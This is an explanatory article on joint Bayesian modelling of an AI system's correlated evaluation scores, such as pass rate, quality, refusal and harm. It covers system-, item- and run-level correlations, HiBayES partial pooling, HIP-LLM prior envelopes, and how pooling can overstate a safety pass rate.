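# Joint Bayesian models for the correlated evaluation scores of a single AI system

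## Several scores for one system, and the ways they can be correlated

A joint Bayesian model of evaluation scores is a single statistical model for several measurements of the same AI system. Testers usually measure how often a system completes its tasks, how good its answers are, how often it declines a request and how severe the damage is when something goes wrong. They mostly analyse these measurements separately. A joint model analyses them together, including their correlations (a correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together), and estimates each in its own units. "Bayesian" means that the model describes unknown quantities, such as the system's real failure rate, by probability distributions. Many of the methods come from clinical statistics, because drug trials also measure several outcomes on the same patients.

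One difficulty is that the scores differ in kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard test sets). They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and that only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. They also object to treating a refusal rate as a measure of harm. An evaluator who cares about both refusals and harm has to measure each, which gives two scores on different scales that may or may not be related.

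### One agent, four metrics

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent that can carry out office tasks on a computer by itself. An evaluator gives the agent 200 tasks, with five attempts at each. For each attempt, a script checks whether the agent finished the task, and a grader scores the quality of the result from 0 to 10. Judging harm requires experts, who are expensive, so they rate only the first attempt on 40 of the tasks, scoring any damage (such as deleted files or leaked addresses) from 0 to 5. The refusal rate comes from a separate test of 300 requests, some dangerous and some merely sensitive, none of which are among the 200 tasks.

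A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on a test into a number. The pass rate, the mean quality mark, the refusal rate and the mean harm rating are four metrics. Each task or request is an item, and each attempt at an item is a run. Here, a system is the whole configuration, as in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), so a new prompt template makes a new system even if the language model stays the same.

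Nobody cares much about these particular 200 tasks. The firm wants the true score, the value a metric would take with unlimited items and runs of the kind tested. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which summarises guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws the same line between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" over the wider universe of similar ones. The true score is the generalized kind. Two sorts of luck stand between it and the observed average: which items the evaluator happened to pick, and how the runs happened to fall. With $n$ items and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

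$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nr},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the system's success from item to item and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ its variance from run to run on one item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) has the names data noise and prediction noise for these. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The split can differ a lot behind equal averages: in NIST's data, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of logical fallacies, but they were more consistent on each table question and varied more between one table question and the next.

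Before any harm ratings come in, the evaluator has some view of how often the agent does damage. The prior is that view, written as a probability distribution, and the posterior is the distribution after the data. Bayes' rule connects them, in the form that *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* gives it:

$$p(\theta \mid X) \propto L(X \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown rate, $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data $X$ given $\theta$. Say the experts find damage in 4 of their 40 runs. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible under the prior, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 37. Its mean is 12%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 4% and 23%, a range called a 95% credible interval.

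The textbook formula, which rests on the central limit theorem, would give roughly 1% to 19% for the same data. The difference matters at this sample size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared interval methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items each. With few items, only the Bayesian intervals and the classical Wilson intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

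### What the simple treatments lose

The most common way to present the four results is to print four separate lines. This keeps every metric in its own units but doesn't show how the metrics are related. Suppose that, of the 40 runs the experts rated, 28 passed and 36 were free of damage. From those two counts alone, the number of runs that were both useful and safe could be anything from 24 to 28. This range matters to a firm that will only ever use the finished work, because the share of that work that is damaging could be anywhere from zero to one in seven.

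A weighted index loses the metrics' original units. Ackerman and colleagues describe a standard method that rescales each metric by its mean and standard deviation across all systems tested, flips the sign where lower is better, and then averages the results with weights the user chooses. This method fails when there is only one system, because the mean across systems is then that system's own mean, and every rescaled metric averages to zero. It also requires each metric to have a direction that counts as better. The refusal rate in the example has none, since refusing a dangerous request is good and refusing a sensitive but legitimate one is bad.

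Fixed weights on the raw scores avoid the collapse, but how much the choice of weights matters depends on the case. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online shop, weights business results, reliability and continuity at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The top four of its seven models, and the last, kept their places under two other weightings. *BenchScope* (2026) found much less stable rankings on a public leaderboard of 4,576 models. Two of the six benchmarks there correlated at 0.96, so the composite in effect counted one ability twice, and a moderate change of weights put a different model on top 19% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Someone with a single system has nothing to rank, but the weights still change its score. The best model on *StoreBench* scores 0.614, 0.700 or 0.748 depending on the weights.

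Complete pooling goes further and assumes that all the metrics measure one common true score. The evaluator would classify every result as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and calculate the overall share that is acceptable. With 1,000 task runs, 300 requests and 40 harm ratings, the harm test supplies 3% of the results, so doubling the damage rate from 10% to 20% would shift the pooled score by only 0.3 percentage points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports the same effect on a real leaderboard, where the pooled score mostly reflected the largest benchmark, while most of the random error in an equal-weight index came from the smallest. The agent's harm test would likewise supply most of the random error in an equal-weight index, because it has the fewest results.

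A joint model offers two things that these treatments do not. One is a better estimate of a metric with little data, because the model also uses information from metrics that have more. *Multivariate meta-analysis of mixed outcomes* gives a clinical example with two measures of rheumatoid arthritis, a disability questionnaire and a disease activity score. Eight groups of patients had questionnaire results. A joint model could also use ten more groups with only the activity score, and it narrowed the interval for the questionnaire by 25%. That gain came from the ten additional groups, and an evaluator with one agent has no comparable data to add.

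A joint model also gives probabilities for joint events, such as completing a task safely. Scoring such events is already common in robotics. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot control models, sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure, so a run that completes the task still counts as unsafe if it does damage on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that safe failures need to be divided further, because a machine that keeps stopping unnecessarily is safe but useless. *SkillHarness* (2026) reports a similar measure for computer-using agents, the "completion under policy" rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes within the rules. By the paper's formulas, the gap between the plain completion rate and this joint rate is the share of tasks completed in breach of policy, so a large gap indicates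 an effective agent that breaks rules. The paper mistakenly interprets a large gap as the sign of a safe but ineffective agent.

None of this needs a model if every run has both scores, because the evaluator can just count. A model is useful when 960 of the 1,000 runs have a pass result but no harm rating, and the evaluator wants to use those runs too. With a model, the evaluator can also estimate joint probabilities about true scores instead of single runs, such as the probability that this agent's true pass rate exceeds 65% *and* its true damage rate is below 15%. *Multivariate meta-analysis using individual participant data* makes similar joint inferences about the effect of treatment on two measures of blood pressure. To estimate such a probability, a computer produces thousands of random draws from the posterior and calculates the share that meet both conditions. That share depends on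 the correlations in the model, and "the correlation between quality and harm" can mean at least three things.

### Three correlations under one name

Two metrics have run-level correlation when their scores on the same run tend to be high or low together. They have item-level correlation when items that are hard for a system on one metric tend to be hard for that system on the other. They have system-level correlation when systems with a high true score on one metric tend to have a high true score on the other. The invented figures below show quality marks and harm ratings for two versions of the agent on two tasks, with two runs of each.

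| Version | Task | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Easy | quality 8, harm 0 | quality 6, harm 1 | quality 7, harm 0.5 |
| Older | Hard | quality 4, harm 2 | quality 2, harm 3 | quality 3, harm 2.5 |
| Newer | Easy | quality 10, harm 2 | quality 8, harm 3 | quality 9, harm 2.5 |
| Newer | Hard | quality 6, harm 4 | quality 4, harm 5 | quality 5, harm 4.5 |

Within any row, the run with the better answer does less harm, so the run-level correlation is negative. Within either version, the hard task has lower quality and more harm, so the item-level correlation is negative too. But the newer version averages 7 for quality and 3.5 for harm, against 5 and 1.5 for the older one. Between versions, quality and harm go up together. (Two versions can show a direction and no more: any two points lie on a line.)

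Pooling all eight runs gives a correlation of −0.41, which combines variation at the system, item and run levels and could mislead someone into concluding that better agents are safer. Covariances, which are correlations multiplied by the two standard deviations, add up across levels. Here the system level contributes +1, the item level −2 and the run level −0.5, for a total of −1.5. Clinical statisticians use the same decomposition with two levels. In *A regression-based method for detecting publication bias in multivariate meta-analysis* (2020), the covariance of two outcomes is the sum of a within-study part and a between-study part.

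In real AI systems too, two scores can be negatively correlated within each system but positively correlated across systems. Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four of them answer each question twenty times. For the same model and question, shorter chains were more often right. On one mathematics competition, the largest model got 83% with its shortest chains and 40% with its longest. Harder questions also drew longer chains, so length and correctness were negatively correlated across questions as well. Across models, however, those with longer average chains mostly scored higher. The largest model averaged about 19,000 tokens (word fragments) and 78% on the mathematics tests, while a smaller one averaged about 11,000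 tokens and 56%. This comparison covers only four models, one of which doesn't fit the pattern, but *MMR-Life* (2026) found the same upward trend across 14 models on questions about sets of images.

Correlations involving safety scores may not even have a consistent sign within a single level. In *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, failed runs were much riskier than successful ones, though that comparison mixes the run and item levels, since failures are presumably concentrated on hard tasks. Across control policies, the relation between success and safety depended on which set of tasks the researchers used, and on the more complex set the more capable policies tended to be less safe. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that such reversals are most likely when people carry a conclusion from one level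 to another.

Even when a correlation has the same sign across models as across single answers, its size can differ. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) measured agreement between AI judges and found that their scores correlated at 0.99 across whole models and at 0.72 across single answers.

### What one system can reveal

The single agent's pass results and quality marks come from the same runs, five per task, which is enough to separate two of the three levels, item and run. The covariance between passing and quality on the *same* run contains an item part and a run part. The covariance between passing on one run and quality on *another* run of the same task contains only the item part, because luck on one run doesn't affect another. Subtracting the second covariance from the first leaves the run part. This works even for the harm ratings, though there is only one per task, because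 the evaluator can compare each rating with the pass results of the other four runs. With 40 tasks and four cases of damage, the estimate will be very rough.

The refusal test shares no items with any other test, so there are no pairs to correlate. This matters little, because the chance errors of the two tests are independent. Riley, Abrams and colleagues (2007), in *Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis and the estimation of between-study correlation*, make the same assumption for a cancer test, where one error rate comes from patients with the disease and the other from patients without it.

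The system-level correlation between two metrics cannot be estimated from a single system. *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* (2018) sets out the standard two-level model for clinical trials, which treats each trial's pair of true scores as one draw from a distribution with means $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, standard deviations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and a correlation $\rho$. If systems take the place of trials, four metrics on one agent give four true scores, and therefore only one point for any two metrics. More tasks and more runs would locate that point more precisely but would not add other points.

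One point reveals almost nothing about $\rho$ if the means are unknown and their priors vague, because the means can move to wherever the point is, and any correlation then fits it about equally well. If the evaluator knew the means and spreads of both metrics across systems, and this agent scored one standard deviation above the mean on each, a correlation of 0.5 would make that outcome a little under four times as likely as a correlation of −0.5 would. This is still weak evidence, and the evaluator must have learned the means and spreads from other systems. The posterior for $\rho$ therefore stays close to its prior, though the software will still report it. An evaluator who begins with every correlation from −1 to 1 equally plausible has a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.95, and will have much the same interval after the evaluation.

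This limit is well known in clinical research. Younes, Claude and Paoletti (2021), in *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*, point out that a single trial can show whether two outcomes are associated in patients, but it takes several trials to show whether a treatment's effect on one outcome is associated with its effect on the other. These two associations can differ greatly in strength. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery later had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44), but a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. A single trial, however large,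 could not have shown that the second association was so weak.

The missing correlation matters because it is the one that lets the average of one metric inform the average of another when the two tests share no items. Suppose the agent's true refusal rate is known to be high compared with similar agents. Whether that should raise or lower the estimate of its harm depends on how refusal and harm are correlated *across agents*. Knowing one true score exactly reduces the standard deviation of the other by 13% if the system-level correlation is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

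Correlations at the run and item levels determine how often a run is both useful and safe, and how much evidence the data contain. If the chance errors of two equally precise estimates on a common scale correlate at 0.8, averaging the estimates lowers the variance by 10%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Item-level correlation can also be used to correct for an unrepresentative sample of items. If the agent passed 70% of the runs on the 40 tasks that the experts looked at, but only 60% over all 200, those 40 were easier than average. The harm estimate should then go up if harder tasks bring more damage.

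The system-level correlation therefore has to come from outside the evaluation. Other systems can supply it if the evaluator is willing to treat the new agent as exchangeable with them, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes it from the group. A few systems are not enough. Riley and colleagues fitted the two-level model to ten studies of a bladder cancer marker and estimated the correlation at exactly −1, which they attribute to small numbers of studies or large variation within them. Earlier versions of the same agent are more similar to it, but there are usually few of them, and the correlation can also change over time. Buyse and colleagues note that in advanced colorectal cancer, an early outcome explained 0.98 of the variation in survival benefit in one set of trials but 0.46 in a later and larger set.

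*Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* mentions splitting the data by hospital when there are few trials. An evaluator could likewise split one system into several by running the agent under a dozen prompts and settings, each of which counts as a system under the definition above. That yields a correlation across settings of one agent, and using it as the correlation across agents requires the further assumption that the two are similar. Partial pooling, which draws each metric's true score towards a common mean, also assumes a relation between the metrics.

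Judgement about the correlation can also enter through the prior. *Bayesian bivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic test studies with interpretable priors* (2015) defends a prior that favours a negative correlation between the two accuracy rates of a medical test, because experience shows that one usually falls as the other rises. Such a prior can stabilise an analysis of few studies. The paper also warns that under the inverse Wishart prior, a popular default, the estimated correlation may depend on the variances and be too large. Data from one system will hardly correct the prior, so a poorly chosen default will directly affect the result.

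The worst option is to use the other levels to estimate the missing system-level correlation. *Dealing with partial missing correlations in multivariate and surrogate meta-analyses* (2026) describes a shortcut from 2008 that uses one correlation parameter for both levels. This can be a reasonable simplification with many trials. With one agent, all the information about the merged parameter would come from runs and items, and in the table above it would have the wrong sign for versions. It is more honest to fix the system-level correlation at a series of values and see where the conclusion changes, as *Tipping point analysis for the between-arm correlation in an arm-based evidence synthesis* does for clinical trials. If the agent's harm estimate satisfies the firm's limit at every correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, the unknown correlation hardly matters. If it satisfies the limit only above 0.3,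 someone has to justify assuming a correlation that high.

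## One language model on several benchmarks

Partial pooling is the simplest way to use one metric in estimating another. It treats the system's true scores on several tests as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the tests, and moves each estimate towards the common mean. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released software for such analyses in 2025. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains the statistics behind the software. Its opening example has a single language model and two groups of tests, one much larger than the other.

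### The HiBayES model, line by line

The language model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It answered 1,257 coding questions, from a set of basic Python exercises (MBPP) and a set of data-science problems (DS-1000). It also answered 6,768 "reasoning" questions, which are really reading comprehension (BoolQ and RACE-H). The analysis uses one run per question and merges the two sets within each group, so the data shrink to two counts of correct answers. With $y_j$ correct answers among the $n_j$ questions of group $j$, the model is

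$$
\begin{aligned}
y_j &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, \theta_j)\\
\text{logit}(\theta_j) &= \eta_j\\
\eta_j &\sim \text{Normal}(\bar\mu, \sigma)\\
\bar\mu &= \mu_0 + \sigma_0 z\\
\mu_0 &\sim \text{Normal}(0,1),\quad \sigma_0 \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.5),\quad z \sim \text{Normal}(0,1)\\
\sigma &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The binomial line gives the probability of $y_j$ correct answers when each question has the same chance $\theta_j$ of success. Questions differ in difficulty, but the line still holds when each question is run once, because a question picked at random has success probability $\theta_j$. With five runs per question it would be wrong, since runs of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

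The logit, $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$, maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the normal distribution in the next line cannot produce a success rate above 100%. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 88% has a logit of 2.

The third line makes the model joint by drawing both groups' logits from one normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the observed scores are close together, the posterior puts more weight on small values of $\sigma$, which pulls the estimates towards each other. If the scores are far apart, the posterior shifts towards larger values of $\sigma$ and each estimate stays near its own group's observed score.

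A single system has only one common mean, so the data cannot separate $\mu_0$ from $\sigma_0 z$. Together they act as a single prior on $\bar\mu$ with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which covers success rates from roughly 10% to 90%. The prior on $\sigma$, a normal distribution folded at zero, is far tighter. Near 50%, a logit difference of 0.1 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points, so before seeing any data we expect the two groups to score within a few points of each other.

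The posterior mean was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

### What the hierarchy changed

Luettgau and colleagues compare this result with a t-test, the standard significance test for a difference between two averages, which gave t = 27.30 (p < 0.001). They object that a paired t-test needs two lists of equal length, so the analyst must pad the coding results or discard some reasoning results. That is true of the paired test, but the coding and reasoning questions don't come in pairs. An ordinary comparison of two proportions works with samples of unequal size and gives a gap of about 25 standard errors. All of these methods show that Claude did better at reasoning than at coding.

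The warning that conventional error bars are "too narrow" also needs correcting. The plots compare a standard error, which covers about 68% of the probability, with a 95% interval from the Bayesian model. The conventional 95% interval for a score of 47% on 1,257 questions is 44% to 50%, almost identical to the model's. Partial pooling had very little effect because there were thousands of questions.

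The overall score did change, from a raw average of about 78% to an estimate midway between the two groups' scores. The raw average is pulled toward the reasoning score because 84% of the 8,025 questions are reasoning questions. Averaging the two groups' percentages would give a similar number to the Bayesian model's estimate, but the model also gives an uncertainty interval. That interval covers both groups' scores, because two groups of tests are a tiny sample of all the tests one might have chosen.

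One of the paper's rules could be seriously misleading in a small evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues call two scores different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. Suppose a system passes 5 items on a 12-item test. With a flat prior, its interval runs from about 19% to 68%, which contains the whole coding interval. Under the rule, the two scores would count as equivalent merely because the small test has so little data. It would be better to use the existing posterior draws to compute the probability that the two true scores lie within, say, five points of each other.

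*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four methods: plain confidence intervals, a bootstrap over single items, a bootstrap over whole clusters of items, and hierarchical Bayesian models. (A bootstrap recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data.) Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could suggest spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On a test of AI agents, estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with the hierarchical model than with the cluster bootstrap.

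However, a strong prior keeps an estimate stable at any sample size, whether or not the estimate is accurate. The fourfold figure is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the priors were reasonable.

### Which accuracy is uncertain

How much a joint model should adjust a score depends on the score's sampling error, which depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) bases its analysis on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of the same kind.

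Suppose the evaluator runs every item on the 12-item test a hundred times, and the system always passes the same five and always fails the other seven. Its benchmark accuracy is then 42% with practically no uncertainty. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 14 points, because another dozen items might have been easier or harder for it. Pooling could therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy a lot, but not the estimate of benchmark accuracy.

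Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST compares the resulting intervals for GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling the questions, which are fixed. It is valid for generalized accuracy, and more runs per item can narrow it. Mixed models, which include HiBayES, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator who doesn't state which one they mean can report a winner that another sample of questions would not confirm.

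HiBayES applies the same idea one level higher. Its common mean $\bar\mu$ is accuracy over a universe of *benchmarks*, and the evaluator has seen two of them.

### How far a score moves

The strength of the pull follows from Bayes' rule. Let $y$ be the observed score on one test, $s$ its sampling error, and $\theta$ the true score. Suppose the true scores of all the tests have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that both distributions are normal. ($\tau$ plays the part of $\sigma$ in HiBayES, but in percentage points.) Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

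$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ produces another normal distribution. Its precision, meaning one divided by its variance, is the sum of the two precisions $1/s^2$ and $1/\tau^2$, and its mean is the average of $y$ and $\mu$ weighted by those precisions:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{y/s^2 + \mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2} = w\,y + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

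The posterior standard deviation is $s\sqrt{w}$. The estimate for a test is close to its observed score when $\tau$ is large compared with $s$, and close to the common mean when $\tau$ is small compared with $s$.

Now suppose the common mean is 70% and the system passes 5 of 12 items, a raw score of 42%. The sampling error, calculated from the common mean, is $s = \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/12}$, or 13.2 points. The remaining results depend on $\tau$. The last column of the table gives the posterior probability that the true pass rate is above 60%, a limit the firm might have set.

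| Spread of true scores, τ | Weight on own data, w | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.02 | 69% | 66% to 73% | over 99% |
| 8 points | 0.27 | 62% | 49% to 76% | 64% |
| 20 points | 0.70 | 50% | 29% to 72% | 19% |
| No pooling | 1 | 42% | 16% to 68% | 8% |

The same 12 results support either a comfortable pass or a clear fail, depending on a number that does not come from those results.

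If the small test is one of many similar tests, such as arithmetic tests, the row for 8 points may well give the best estimate available. When the true scores do have a spread of 8 points, pooling cuts the average squared error by about three quarters, from 175 to 47 squared percentage points. But this is an average over the whole group of tests, and pooling increases the expected error for an unusual one.

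Suppose the 12 items are the safety test, kept short because an expert must grade each one, and the 70% comes from coding and reading tests. If the system's true safety pass rate is 40%, then at $\tau = 8$ the pooled estimate will average 62% over repeated tests of this size. The model's fairly narrow interval would then imply that a system which fails most safety items probably meets the limit, because the system scores well on coding and reading. Pooling can also bias the estimate downward, since a system that passes all 12 items gets an estimate of 78%, but overestimating safety is the more serious error for a firm deciding on a release.

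Since $s^2 = \mu(1-\mu)/n$, the weight can also be written as $n/(n+k)$, where $k = \mu(1-\mu)/\tau^2$. At $\tau = 8$, $k$ is 33, so pooling is like adding 33 imaginary items with a 70% pass rate to the 12 real ones. For its own data to get 90% of the weight, the safety test would need about 295 items at $\tau = 8$ and 47 at $\tau = 20$. Both figures assume independent items. If the test includes near-copies of the same prompt, its sampling error is larger than the formula gives.

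### What a common prior assumes

Giving every test the same normal prior requires the true scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the names of the tests would not change the evaluator's expectations. The results may still differ greatly from test to test.

Evaluators usually know too much about the tests to expect a new model to score alike on all of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same four benchmarks that HiBayES used. All four models scored between 44% and 47% on the Python exercises and between 88% and 91% on the yes/no reading questions. Most of the 37-point gap in Claude's results is therefore presumably due to a difference between the tests that would affect nearly every model.

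The remedy is to pool something that *is* plausibly exchangeable, such as the difference between this system's score and the usual score of comparable systems on the same test. If comparable systems average 40% on the 12-item test, 5 passes are an ordinary result and there is no reason to pull the score towards 70%. This requires results from other systems, which do not exist for a brand-new safety test.

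The label "safety" is prior knowledge. An evaluator who suspects that developers train harder for capability than for safety, or the reverse, already distinguishes the safety test from the others. That test can have its own prior or share one only with other safety tests, though whether even the safety scores belong together depends on the evidence.

A common prior also fixes how the tests correlate. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the prior on the common mean. Before any data, each logit has variance $\omega^2 + \sigma^2$, and any two logits have covariance $\omega^2$, because they share the common mean and nothing else. Their correlation is therefore

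$$\rho = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\sigma^2}$$

for *every* pair. Coding is as closely related to reading as to more coding, or to refusing dangerous requests. The correlation also cannot be negative, which rules out pooling two metrics that pull against each other, as helpfulness and caution might. With the HiBayES priors, $\omega^2$ is 1.25 and $\sigma^2$ averages 0.01, which makes the correlation about 0.99.

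This is the system-level correlation, which cannot be learned from a single system. The spread of the system's scores gives some information about $\sigma$, but the scores give almost none about $\omega$ because there is only one common mean. A model with a separate correlation for each pair of benchmarks would be more realistic, but it would need results from many systems, and HiBayES does not attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement lists correlations across related tasks and domains among possible extensions. Luettgau and colleagues would like to learn, for example, whether a model's scores in college computer science are more closely associated with its success at hacking exercises than its scores in philosophy are.

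### When a few tests must supply the spread

Estimates of $\tau$ are usually very imprecise because evaluators have only a handful of benchmarks. Suppose the scores on four large benchmarks, measured without error, have a standard deviation of 10 points. The classical 95% interval for $\tau$ then runs from 5.7 to 37 points. Across that range, the estimate for the 12-item test falls from 66% to 45%. With twenty benchmarks and the same observed standard deviation, the interval would run from 7.6 to 14.6 points, and the estimate would fall from 63% to 55%. Adding questions to the four benchmarks would not narrow the interval, because its width comes from having so few benchmarks.

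The prior on $\tau$ supplies the missing information, and it has a strong effect on Claude's results. Claude's two scores have logits of −0.12 and 1.66, each 0.89 from their midpoint. A rough calculation with the HiBayES priors puts the posterior for $\sigma$ near 0.35, so the prior holds the spread to about 40% of what the two scores alone suggest. The estimates for the two benchmarks still stay close to the published scores. With 1,257 questions, the coding estimate moves by roughly half a point.

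The model's HalfNormal(0.1) prior has no visible effect in the example it was published for, but it would substantially change the estimate for a small third test. Around the common mean, a logit spread of 0.35 corresponds to 7 or 8 points, so the software would treat a 12-item safety test added to this analysis about as in the table's row for $\tau = 8$ and report a pass rate in the low sixties. Using the standard deviation of the two observed scores, 26 points, would instead put the estimate near 48%. The prior accounts for the difference of about 14 points.

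### HIP-LLM and a range of priors

If no single prior on the spread is defensible, an evaluator can use many and report how far the answers range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this in a method they call HIP-LLM, which comes from software reliability engineering. They model each benchmark with a beta distribution:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_{ij} &\sim \text{Binomial}(N_{ij}, \theta_{ij})\\
\theta_{ij} &\sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu_i\nu_i,\ (1-\mu_i)\nu_i\big)\\
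\mu_i &\sim \text{Beta}(a_i,b_i),\quad \nu_i \sim \text{Gamma}(c_i,d_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $C_{ij}$ counts the correct answers among the $N_{ij}$ questions of benchmark $j$ in domain $i$, such as coding. $\mu_i$ is the domain's mean, and $\nu_i$, like $k$ above, is the number of imaginary items that the prior is worth. Given both, the estimate for a benchmark is $(C_{ij} + \mu_i\nu_i)/(N_{ij}+\nu_i)$. The evaluator gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ each an interval instead of a fixed value. The software fits the model for many combinations (160 per domain in the standard setup) and reports the outer limits of all the posteriors, called an envelope. For the 12-item test, letting $\tau$ range from 8 to 20 points would give an estimate of 50% to 62%, with outer 95% limits of 29% and 76%. This answer is less precise than any single row of the table, but more truthful for someone who does not know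 $\tau$.

Choosing intervals for four abstract parameters is hard. In the paper's example, an assessor believes that a model's reliability in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9. This belief becomes an interval of 8 to 18 for $a$ and 2 to 4 for $b$. The prior mean is $a/(a+b)$, so $a = 8$ and $b = 4$ give 0.67, well below the assessor's range. The envelope therefore includes posteriors based on priors that contradict the assessor's belief.

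HIP-LLM also requires an operational profile, which is the expected mix of uses. The overall reliability is $p_L = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\theta_{ij}$, where $W_i$ is the share of use that falls in domain $i$ and $\Omega_{ij}$ is the share of that domain's use that resembles benchmark $j$. In the paper's accuracy table, GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. Its success rate would be 87% for a user whose work is nine-tenths like BoolQ and one-tenth like RACE-H, and 59% for a user with the opposite mix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the mix hardly matters. The 55% figure should be treated with caution, because the paper's description of its posterior plots places GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, which is impossible if the other three scored 82% or more. An operational profile makes the benchmark weights explicit, whereas in a pooled average they depend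 on how many questions each test happens to have. It does not justify trading safety scores against coding scores at a fixed rate.

HiBayES and HIP-LLM differ in what they treat as exchangeable. HiBayES pools coding with reasoning. HIP-LLM pools only within a domain and treats domains as independent, on the grounds that coding and law, for instance, require different skills. The results of a single system cannot show which view is correct. In HIP-LLM, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the grouping to the assessor, who can place two related domains under a new, broader one. The assessor can also give a safety test its own domain so that it is not pooled with capability scores. HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, with a fresh session for each, so it excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

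To compare the methods, they simulated a system with two domains, two benchmarks in each, and a known overall reliability of 58.6%. The smaller samples had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 items, and the larger ones ten times as many. These are the results that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give in the 2026 journal version for the case in which the evaluator knows the true mix of uses:

| Method | Median, smaller samples | 90% interval | Median, larger samples | 90% interval |
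|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling, flat prior | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% | 59.3% | 58.4% to 60.2% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% | 59.3% | 58.4% to 60.3% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% | 57.8% to 58.0% | 58.3% to 60.2% |

Pooling with HiBayES moved the estimate by 0.3 points in the smaller samples and 0.01 points in the larger ones. Using the wrong mix of uses mattered more, since weighting by dataset size shifted the unpooled estimate by 0.5 points in the smaller samples. The authors conclude that hierarchical smoothing can add bias when data are scarce, but the table gives only one simulated result per setting, and 0.3 points is small compared with a posterior standard deviation of about 1.7.

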